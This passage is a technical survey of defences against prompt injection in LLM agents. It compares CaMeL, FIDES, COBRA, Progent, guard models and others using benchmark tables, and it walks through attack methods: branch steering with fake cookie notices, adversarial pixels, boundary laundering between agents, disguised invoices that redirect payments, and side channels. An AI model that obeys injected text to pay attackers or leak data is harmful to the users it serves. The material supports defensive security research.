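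The researchers used Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorems also cover the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model. A proof about a simplified description could miss errors in the real code.

Ordinary noninterference needed two changes. LLMs are random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of different outputs. Programs can also stop or run forever, and the theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. Suppose a program produces these public outputs:

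| Secret | "Yes" | "No" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0% |

The theorem permits this difference because the two rows would match if the program always finished. More precisely, it requires a single set of probabilities, adding up to at most 100%, that is at least as high as both rows for every output. Here, 60% and 40% meet that requirement. If secret A gave "yes" 90% of the time and secret B gave "no" 90% of the time, the probabilities would have to add up to at least 180%, so the theorem rules this out.

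The proof also limits the size of the leak. The statistical distance between the two sets of outputs (half the sum of the differences) can't exceed the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both are 10%.

### The assumptions

Even a perfect proof depends on assumptions about the world outside the code. The guarantee against injection has five main ones.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
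|---|---|
| Code checks every action | The private message leaves through a program that the check doesn't cover |
| The policy forbids the harm | The injection achieves its goal through a permitted call |
| The labels are right | Code treats the stranger's text as trusted |
| The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy | The attacker's instructions shape the plan itself |
| The harm is an action | The manager receives a false summary |

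Researchers have found failures of each.

### Actions that the check can't see

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the cursor. This makes actions hard to check, because a click's coordinates alone give a policy little basis for allowing or blocking it.

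COBRA, the system presented in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), checks the web request that an agent's click causes instead of the click itself. It also checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to offer tools to agents. A web request or tool call names a destination and an operation, which code can compare with the policy.

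COBRA's web check can't inspect actions that take another route. For example, an email program may send messages directly through a mail protocol, and a desktop application may write straight to the disk. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents, 30 of the 51 attacks used channels that the web check doesn't inspect. These attacks still failed because COBRA also fixes the plan in advance, and the plan didn't contain the actions they required.

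A dishonest service can also do something other than what the agent requested. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks by malicious tool providers. COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or the arguments it passed. In the other 13, the call was identical to a legitimate one and the harm happened inside the provider's server, so no check on the agent's side could have told the two apart.

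Sometimes the request doesn't contain the value a rule needs to check. For example, a shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers, so code can't enforce a limit on the total price. The agent has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one.

### Harm within the policy: branch steering

If a fixed plan contains branches, an attacker may be able to choose which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. When they adapted CaMeL to computer use, leaving out its data policies, the average plan had 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 on AgentDojo, because the planner can't know in advance what will be on the screen.

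Many of those branches handle routine obstacles such as cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement and make it look like a cookie notice. The plan includes a step to dismiss such notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The agent follows its plan throughout, and the attacker doesn't have to inject any instructions.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences against this. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to verify the first model's findings. Fake notices built into the page's code got past the comparison. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels, calculated from the model's gradients, got past both defences. These defences are probabilistic because they depend on models correctly interpreting what an attacker shows them.

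In COBRA, a model writes the plan before the agent sees any web page, and lists the sites, operations and values that each branch of the plan may use. Code then enforces the list. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on a benchmark they built of 101 tasks. On the cases that other agents could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan but no data policies. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA.

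The zero attack success rate may not reflect harm that COBRA's constraints permit, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that point. A model writes those constraints, and in CapLite's tests, rules written by small models had many faults.

In another of the COBRA tests, the detail of the policy affected how many attacks it blocked. In one case, the user asks the agent to comment on a bug report on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The injected instruction is to add an access key to a project on the same site. A rule that lists only permitted sites allows this, while a rule that lists permitted operations blocks it. With only sites listed, COBRA blocked all five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 attacks within a permitted site succeeded. With an approved list of each site's operations, it blocked all 19.

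### Untrusted text that becomes trusted

Labels are often wrong because a developer made a mistake. In FIDES, for instance, the label on a tool's result depends on a list of the stored data the tool may have read. If a developer leaves a source off the list, the label can be too permissive. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL tracks labels incorrectly in some cases. When a program inserted an untrusted value into fixed text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

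Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which a main agent, the orchestrator, gives tasks to specialised agents. Each specialised agent treats the orchestrator as its user. They protected every agent with CaMeL and ran the following test:

1. The user asks the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants.
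2. The orchestrator asks a database agent for the applicants' details. An attacker has hidden an instruction among them. CaMeL keeps the details away from both agents' planners, so their plans don't change.
3. The orchestrator's program puts a summary of the details into a message to the notification agent. The attacker's instruction survives in the summary.
4. The notification agent receives the message as its user's request. Its planner reads the instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

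All three agents worked as designed, but the system failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that it can happen in any system of this kind with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, as long as agents can include tool results in their requests to each other. This is because some user request will always lead an agent to pass on untrusted data as part of an instruction.

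Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner sees only the instruction. Code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the variables keep their labels as they move between agents.

To measure the effect, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran the benchmark's 949 attacked cases on five models.

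| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL in each agent | ASR with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks. The average attack success rate was 0.2%, or about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all of them through boundary laundering. The problem still matters because the benchmark's attacks are static and don't target the boundary between agents, so an attacker who knew about the weakness could probably do better. Some models also resist these attacks easily, as GPT-5.5 did when it had a success rate of zero without any defence.

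None of the agents used CaMeL's data policies, so the results concern only which tools the agents called. Policies might not have helped the notification agent, because CaMeL treats values in the user's request as trusted, and the attacker's address had become part of that request.

### Poisoned requests and misleading answers

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that attackers can trick people into giving an agent a malicious request, as in Anthropic's exercise with the pasted setup instructions. A system that derives its permissions from the request will then authorise the attack. Tallam and Miller propose screening requests for suspicious phrases and links, but this requires a guard model or a list of banned phrases and has the usual weaknesses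 of those defences.

Tool descriptions are a risk because the planner reads them before it writes the plan. A malicious provider can hide instructions in a description, or change it after the user has approved it. COBRA stores a cryptographic hash of each approved description (a short code that changes if the text does) and stops if the current description no longer matches the hash. This check catches changes made after approval, but not malicious instructions that were already in the description when the user approved it.

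Finally, the guarantee covers only actions, so an injection can still put a false claim into the summary that the manager reads. Code can mark the summary as untrusted, but it can't check whether the summary is true. Two of the GitLab and Reddit attacks in the COBRA tests were also out of scope because the harm came from the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post.

### What the LLMbda tests found

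Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in their language and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Banking suite. Randori first runs its plan in a simulated world so it can correct mistakes before it reads any real data. Its planner can also *endorse* a value, that is, relabel untrusted data as trusted. The planner must decide this before it sees the data, and each endorsement is visible in the program.

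The researchers divided the suite's 144 pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, into two categories. In the 97 pairs in category A, the attack needs a tool call that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain. In the 47 pairs in category B, the plan may already include the kind of call the attacker needs, so protection depends on labels and policies. They ran each pair three times, although some CaMeL runs didn't finish.

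| System | Model | User tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, category A | Successful attacks, category B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |
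| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 2 of 141 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 291 | 0 of 141 |

CaMeL resisted 138 of the 141 category B attacks on MiMo-v2.5 without its policy checks, and all 141 with them. If the checks had no effect, all three successful attacks would still occur in the run without checks about one time in eight. The Banking attacks are too weak a test to add much evidence, so the case for policy checks rests mainly on the argument about what the code does.

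A fixed plan should have stopped the two category A attacks that succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so instructions in the file could trigger almost any action without changing the program.

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and many more than CaMeL did with them. However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can relabel data when a task requires it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a sounder interpreter made the agent more useful. Each utility figure also has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points or more, because there were only 16 different user tasks.

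### Why several systems fail on the same cases

Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same pairing of user task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The attacker's payment went through because the planner had endorsed the file's contents in advance. Without that endorsement, Randori would have blocked the attack, but it couldn't have made the legitimate payment either.

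The same case succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, but CaMeL's researchers place it outside their threat model. The only other successful attack was in the Travel suite, where the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's sentence and AgentDojo counted this as a success. Tacit, a system that controls agent-written code through its programming language, also failed only in a case of this kind. Such cases resemble the hotel recommendation that Costa and colleagues set aside for FIDES.

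The payment file poses the same problem as the doctored bill, because labels record where data came from, not whether it is correct. A genuine file and a doctored one produce tool calls with the same labels that differ only in the account number. Unless the policy has other trusted information about that number, it has to allow both payments or refuse both.

To solve this problem, the system needs information from outside the file, such as a saved list of payees or the user's confirmation of the account number. A better interpreter or model can't solve it without that information. AutoDojo also tests requests that don't specify details such as the account number.

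Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems leave similar cases unsolved, and take this as evidence of a general limit. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four systems were tested on the same benchmark, with the same difficult tasks. The argument from identical labels is stronger, because it applies to any system that bases its decisions on origin alone.

### Side channels

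An agent can also leak a secret without putting it into a message. Tallam and Miller list three such side channels:

- **Loop counts.** If a program fetches a public web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can count the visits.
- **Errors.** If a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, anyone who sees whether it failed learns one bit.
- **Timing.** If a task takes longer for some secrets than for others, an observer can estimate the secret from the delay.

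They suggest limiting repetitions, combining repeated calls into one and making programs take the same time whatever the secret is, but they don't report any attacks on real agents through these channels. An attacker would have to observe the agent's behaviour from outside and would also need a plan whose steps depend on the secret. Model response times vary widely, which should make small timing differences hard to detect.

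### What lies outside the guarantee

The usual reply to these failures is that they fall outside the stated guarantee. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network messages from their model. CaMeL's researchers exclude the payment file, and Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity so that branch steering doesn't violate it. The reply is logically correct, because none of these attacks makes a forbidden call run while the assumptions hold.

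The size of the concession in this reply depends on the case. It is fairly small for side channels, which can leak secrets slowly but don't let a stranger make a payment or send a private message. An operator protecting very sensitive data would have to take them seriously, but most others have more urgent problems.

The guarantee covers less when the user lets a document decide what the agent should do. People want agents for tasks like paying a bill or working through a to-do list from an email, so a guarantee that excludes such tasks would exclude a good part of the agent's value.

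The most serious concession is that operators can't easily notice some failures. More than a year after CaMeL's publication, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that installing it in every agent doesn't protect the whole system, though a company could reasonably think it does. Garby and colleagues found the leaks in CaMeL's label tracking by studying its code closely. In both cases, the guarantee depended on an assumption that was easy to overlook.

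Even so, these failures are easier to fix than a classifier's, because developers can correct a missing check or a lost label in code once it is known, and the fix works for every wording of the attack. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap between agents in this way, provided that its interpreter tracks labels correctly. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the branching leak from CaMeL's interpreter, which it builds on.

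## How do the two kinds of defence compare under the same attacker?

Developers have tested their defences with different attacks, models and tasks, so the published attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues tested their adaptive attacks only on probabilistic defences. *AutoDojo* comes closest to a direct comparison because it tests ten defences, including both kinds, against one automated attacker.

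### AutoDojo's attacker

AutoDojo adds an adaptive attacker to the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacker can insert text into something the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill. They don't know the user's request or which defence is in place, and they can't see the agent's tool calls. They learn only how often each text succeeded, as a thief could by counting the payments into their own account.

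For each of the attacker's goals, the program works as follows:

1. It scores some existing attack texts, including AgentDojo's static one. A text's score is the number of user tasks in which the agent reads it and carries out the attacker's goal.
2. An LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, looks at the five best texts and their scores. It guesses what kind of defence is active and why some texts did better than others.
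3. The LLM writes one new text, usually by revising a successful one or combining two.
4. The program scores the new text and adds it to the list. After six rounds, it returns the best new text.

The same injected text has to work for many different requests, as it would in an email from a stranger. The attack also gets only six rounds, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search used hundreds of queries.

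The main tests used AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites, which have 57 user tasks and 389 attacked cases. AutoDojo left out the Workspace suite because in about half of its cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

### Ten defences on one model

The results below are for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The "Reminder" defence adds a sentence before each tool result telling the agent not to follow instructions in that result.

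| Defence | Type | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Clean utility | Change in clean utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | – |
| Reminder | Warning prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% | +1.7 |
| Spotlighting | Warning prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% | −7.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Guard model | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% | −3.5 |
| PIGuard | Guard model | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | −22.8 |
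| Protect AI | Guard model | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | −19.3 |
| DataFilter | Rewriting filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | −1.8 |
| DRIFT | Planned calls, with an LLM validator | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | −17.6 |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | −3.5 |
| ROPE | Rules on where values come from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | −7.1 |
| CaMeL | Fixed program with data policies | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | −40.4 |

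PIGuard and CaMeL both stopped every static attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 109 of 389 cases against PIGuard and in none against CaMeL. The four systems that restrict the agent's actions all had an adaptive ASR below 8%, while the other six were above 15%. Among those four, only DRIFT did worse against the adaptive attacker than against the static one, possibly because part of it works like a guard model.

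Some adaptive ASRs are lower than the static ones because AutoDojo has to return a new text, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker could keep the old text and achieve an ASR of at least 8.2% against Progent and 6.4% against ROPE.

The test may also have been too easy on Progent and DRIFT, which both use an LLM to write their policies or plans. To save money, AutoDojo tuned its attacks with gpt-oss-120b as that LLM, then measured the ASR with GPT-4o. An attacker who tuned attacks against the GPT-4o setup might do better. However, of four other automated attackers with the same budget, none beat AutoDojo against Progent and one beat it against DRIFT.

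Defences that lost more utility weren't always more secure. PIGuard lost far more utility than Progent but still let through more than three times as many adaptive attacks. Small differences in the table mean little, since each configuration ran once and a single user task changes clean utility by 1.75 points. ROPE's results also need independent confirmation, because four of AutoDojo's six authors helped to build ROPE.

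### Other models and harder tasks

The next table gives the adaptive ASR for some of the defences on all five main models.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 26.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
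| Progent | 7.7% | 3.6% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The gap between the two kinds of defence shrinks on models that resist injections by themselves. On Claude Haiku 4.5, seven attacks succeeded with no defence, three with PIGuard and two with CaMeL, too few to rank the two defences. AutoDojo tested only PIGuard on the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, where the adaptive ASR was 8.2% and clean utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

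Progent did much worse on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, its clean utility was 6.7%, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and 12.7% of adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard's adaptive ASR was similar, at 14.8%, but the agent completed 25.0% of its tasks. ROPE did best, with an adaptive ASR of 2.9% and a clean utility of 43.3%. Enforcing rules in code therefore doesn't make a defence better than a guard model if an LLM writes poor rules.

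AutoDojo doesn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs hand-written policies for each suite. Instead, AutoDojo cites an earlier evaluation of CaMeL on AgentDyn, in which no attack succeeded and the agent completed no tasks.

### When the request leaves the decision to someone else

AutoDojo's developers also sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content:

- A **fully specified** request names the action and all its details, such as changing the user's address to one given in the request.
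- A **parameter-open** request names the action but leaves some details to outside content. "Pay the bill in this file" is an example, because the amount and the payee are in the file.
- An **action-open** request leaves the action itself to outside content, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to the list.

The Project X request would probably count as parameter-open, because the user chooses the action but the emails determine what the summary contains.

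The table shows the adaptive ASR for each type on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Action-open (24 cases) | Parameter-open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

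When a request leaves more for the agent to decide, an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction. In one Banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The static attack puts an obvious command in the bill, and PIGuard deletes most of it. AutoDojo's version is an ordinary-looking invoice with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard passes it unchanged because no sentence reads as an order to the agent, and the agent pays the attacker.

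DRIFT and Progent held up better partly because, for many action-open requests, they allow only tools that read data. This prevents an attacker from making the agent change anything, but it also prevents the agent from completing a legitimate to-do list that requires changes.

The evidence for action-open requests is limited. PIGuard's 54.2% represents 13 successful attacks in 24 cases, drawn from only four user requests. One of the four only asks the agent to read a web page. None is in the Travel suite, so differences between suites may explain part of the gap. AgentDyn has 114 action-open cases, and PIGuard's adaptive ASR there followed the same order, at 26.3%, 15.7% and 5.5%. But in one of AgentDyn's three suites, the type of request made no clear difference.

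Even with rules on tool calls, attacks can still succeed more often in action-open cases than in others. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on Progent succeeded in 20.8% of action-open cases (5 of 24) and in under 4% of cases of the other two types.

### An attack on Progent's policy writer

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that developers had validated deterministic defences mainly on static benchmarks. The same practice had made probabilistic defences look strong until adaptive attackers broke them. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledged that Progent's developers had gone beyond static benchmarks by attacking their own policy-writing LLM. Those attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time on GPT-4o.

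Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They wrote an injection that describes the attacker's action as necessary and already authorised, to get the policy writer to permit it. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the test three times.

| Suite | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
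|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The model ignored the injections in the Workspace suite even without a defence, so results from that suite can't be used to compare defences, and including them lowers every average. Without them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The adaptive attack did no better than the static one overall, possibly because it was weak. It used a single hand-written template and no automated search. Narisetty and colleagues also suggest that the disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. AutoDojo's result for Progent is better evidence that rewording alone doesn't help the attacker much, because it comes from a stronger attacker.

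With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45.2% to about 26% in this test, and the agent made about 15 times as many LLM calls. The researchers work for a security company whose products rely on deterministic checks, and they call the results preliminary.

### A comparison of eight frameworks

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of designs, though mostly with static attacks, in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (IPI stands for indirect prompt injection). The table shows the frameworks they ran on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, including two versions of Progent. Each ASR is averaged over several attack wordings.

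| Framework | How it protects the agent | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, Agent Security Bench | Clean utility, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.62% | 31.04% | 80.4% |
| LlamaFirewall | An LLM checks whether each action fits the task | 1.74% | 13.75% | 77.3% |
| Task Shield | LLMs compare tool calls and results with the user's request | 0.94% | 0.32% | 83.5% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request | 0.24% | 4.12% | 72.1% |
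| Tool Filter | A model selects the tools in advance | 2.39% | 6.35% | 70.1% |
| IsolateGPT | One model plans and separate ones carry out the steps | 0.52% | 0.00% | 37.1% |
| CaMeL, without policies | A fixed program | 1.21% | 7.15% | 59.8% |
| Progent, LLM-written rules | Rules on tool calls | 2.72% | 6.30% | 77.3% |
| Progent, hand-written rules | Rules on tool calls | 0.00% | 0.00% | 72.2% |

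Task Shield relies entirely on LLM judgements, yet it had a lower ASR than CaMeL and more utility than any other framework. Its lower ASR doesn't show that it is more secure than CaMeL, because Ji and colleagues switched off everything in CaMeL that needs manual configuration, including the policies that check where a payee or recipient came from. Progent's perfect score is also a special case, because the people who wrote its rules already knew a lot about the tasks. In addition, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found serious scoring faults in Agent Security Bench.

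### Six reasons for failure

Ji and colleagues read the logs of the successful attacks and identified six causes:

- **The wrong tool.** A user asked about the effect of economic changes on clients' investments. ACE, a framework that turns a request into a fixed program, chose an attacker's tool with a similar function to the genuine one.
- **The wrong value.** A user asked for a refund to a friend, so IsolateGPT's plan allowed the agent to read recent transactions and then send money. An injection among the transactions made it send money to the attacker instead.
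- **Incomplete isolation.** CaMeL's program tried to convert a restaurant's rating into a number, but the text also contained an injection. The conversion failed, and the error message carried the injection to the planning model, which added the attacker's hotel booking to the program.
- **A mistaken judge.** LlamaFirewall's LLM decided that opening a new account might help with a request to compare investment portfolios.
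- **Gaps in the policy.** For a request to pay a bill, Progent's LLM restricted which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay.
- **Poor generalisation.** Ji and colleagues suggest that Meta SecAlign did badly because its training used injections in documents, not in tool results.

Developers can fix some of these faults in code, for example by keeping untrusted text out of error messages. The judge's mistakes and the model's poor generalisation are harder to correct, because nobody can list every input that will cause them.

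The researchers then wrote attacks to exploit some of these causes. One attack rewrote the attacker's goal to use tools that the user's task was likely to need, which raised the ASR from 0.95% to 1.90% against CaMeL without policies and from 0.84% to 3.37% against LlamaFirewall. Another gave the judging LLM and the agent different instructions, which raised the ASR from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON.

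These increases are modest, and some may come from differences in scoring. An LLM judged the attacks that used the task's own tools, whereas AgentDojo's code scored the original attacks. Hofer and colleagues found that an LLM judge can count many failed attacks as successes. The attacks were also far weaker than Nasr and colleagues' search, which got past MELON in most cases.

### When does a successful attack refute a guarantee?

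A rule-based system's guarantee covers only the tool calls its policy forbids, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) includes every time the attacker achieves their goal, whether or not a forbidden call was involved. To refute the guarantee, researchers would need a log showing that a forbidden call ran while the guarantee's assumptions held.

Progent's bill case doesn't meet this test. The policy didn't restrict who could be paid, so the code correctly allowed the payment to the attacker. The user still lost money, but the fault was in the policy.

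The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in AutoDojo probably don't meet it either. Seven succeeded on GPT-5.4-mini, all in the Travel suite, and none succeeded in Banking or Slack on any of the five models. One Travel goal is the hotel recommendation, which needs no forbidden tool call. AutoDojo's results don't show which goals the attacks achieved, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

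The error message in Ji and colleagues' test is a more serious problem for CaMeL because it exposed untrusted text to the planning model, which should never see any. No policy was in force, so the booking didn't violate one, but the failure shows that the implementation didn't fully separate the two models.

The ASR of a rule-based system therefore mainly measures how much harm its policy permits. The AutoDojo paper cites a proof by Ma and colleagues that rewording an injection can't get past ROPE if its policies are correct. An attacker facing such a system would do better to look for a harmful action that the policy allows.

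### Attackers who stay within the policy

Few tests cover such actions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for them, with 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts a decision the user's task already requires. In one, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the shop's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. Because the task requires a refund, a rule that allows refunds without checking the amount can't stop the agent from paying too much.

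Across five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time with no defence and 15.4% of the time with a defence that enforces a policy on tools. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but the rate was still 12.1% for attacks that misstated a current fact, such as the authorised refund total.

A more precise policy could prevent some of this harm. In 52 of the 90 cases, the attacker wants to change a structured value such as an amount or an access level. Code could require a refund amount to match the order record, for example, because the user has named that record as the authority. In the other 38 cases, the harm is in free text such as an email body, which is much harder to check with a rule.

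Larger attack budgets also need more testing. Doubling AutoDojo's rounds from six to twelve raised the ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%, but the AutoDojo paper didn't repeat this test on the rule-based systems. Cardei and colleagues varied the budget for CoDA and found that, with human-refined policies, its ASR stayed at zero as the number of tries grew, but the attacker used those tries to look for better wording. None of these studies gave an attacker a large budget to search for harmful actions that the policy of a frontier-model agent would allow.

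Terminal agents do everything by running shell commands, so a rule that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish reading a file from uploading a private key. A policy would have to check what each command does before it runs. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in this setting. On cases chosen because attacks often succeeded, guard models reduced the average ASR from 58.2% to about 44%, and stricter instructions in the prompt reduced it to 14.3%.

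## What do the guarantees cost, and how do deployed agents combine both kinds?

An enforced rule blocks every call it forbids, including some the user wanted. In the tests for *AutoDojo*, CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was 40 percentage points lower than without a defence. The size of the drop depends on the task, the model and whether a person is available to approve blocked calls.

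### Where the cost arises

Suppose a colleague writes in an email about Project X that the latest figures are in a shared file. An undefended assistant can open the file and add the figures to the summary. An assistant that fixed its plan before reading the email has no step for opening the file, so the manager gets a summary without the figures. The defence works by preventing any email from adding steps, so it also blocks harmless suggestions like this one.

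An agent with information-flow rules can open the file, but code may refuse some of its later calls because it has read the email. FIDES avoids many of these refusals by using a quarantined model, which adds model calls. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, FIDES averaged 5.7 rounds of the agent loop and about 2.2 US cents per task, compared with 3.6 rounds and 0.7 cents for a basic agent with the same checks. Costa and colleagues hadn't tried to make FIDES efficient, and they suggest asking the quarantined model several questions at once. Enforced rules don't always raise the cost, since CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent.

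Someone also has to write the policies. Costa and colleagues covered 27 of AgentDojo's tools with three general policies, so the main work was choosing one for each tool. CaMeL requires more detailed policies for each group of tools.

### Tasks with fixed steps and tasks without

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks an agent can plan in advance. For each possible state of the data *d* (the contents of the mailbox, for example), let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all of them:

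⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

The original Project X request is data-independent, while the request to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting is data-dependent.

By their classification, 26 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks need only tools that pass data to one another without a model reading it. Another 51 have fixed steps but need a quarantined model to read some of the data, for instance to summarise it. The remaining 20 are data-dependent. These include only 2 of the 40 Workspace tasks, but 7 of the 16 Banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks.

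Under the policies tested, FIDES should be able to complete all 77 data-independent tasks. Many of the other tasks require the planning model to read untrusted text and then take a consequential action, which the policies forbid.

### FIDES with and without its policy checks

Costa and colleagues ran each planner five times without injections. The table gives the share of user tasks completed, averaged over AgentDojo's four suites.

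| Planner | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The researchers report that, with the checks on in both planners, FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. They also report that FIDES's extra machinery lowers task completion by only 6.3 points, but that figure is for o1 with the checks off. The same comparison with GPT-4o shows a loss of 23.7 points.

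FIDES with checks scores about 34 points lower than the basic planner without checks when both use GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1. None of the earlier figures compares a protected agent with an unprotected one.

Using o1 instead of GPT-4o reduced only part of this loss. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, hiding text lowered task completion by about 6 points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o, but enabling the checks lowered it by 17 points, compared with 11. In Banking, o1 with checks completed 56.2% of tasks, which is exactly the share of tasks that are data-independent. A better planner can't help much with the rest unless the policies change.

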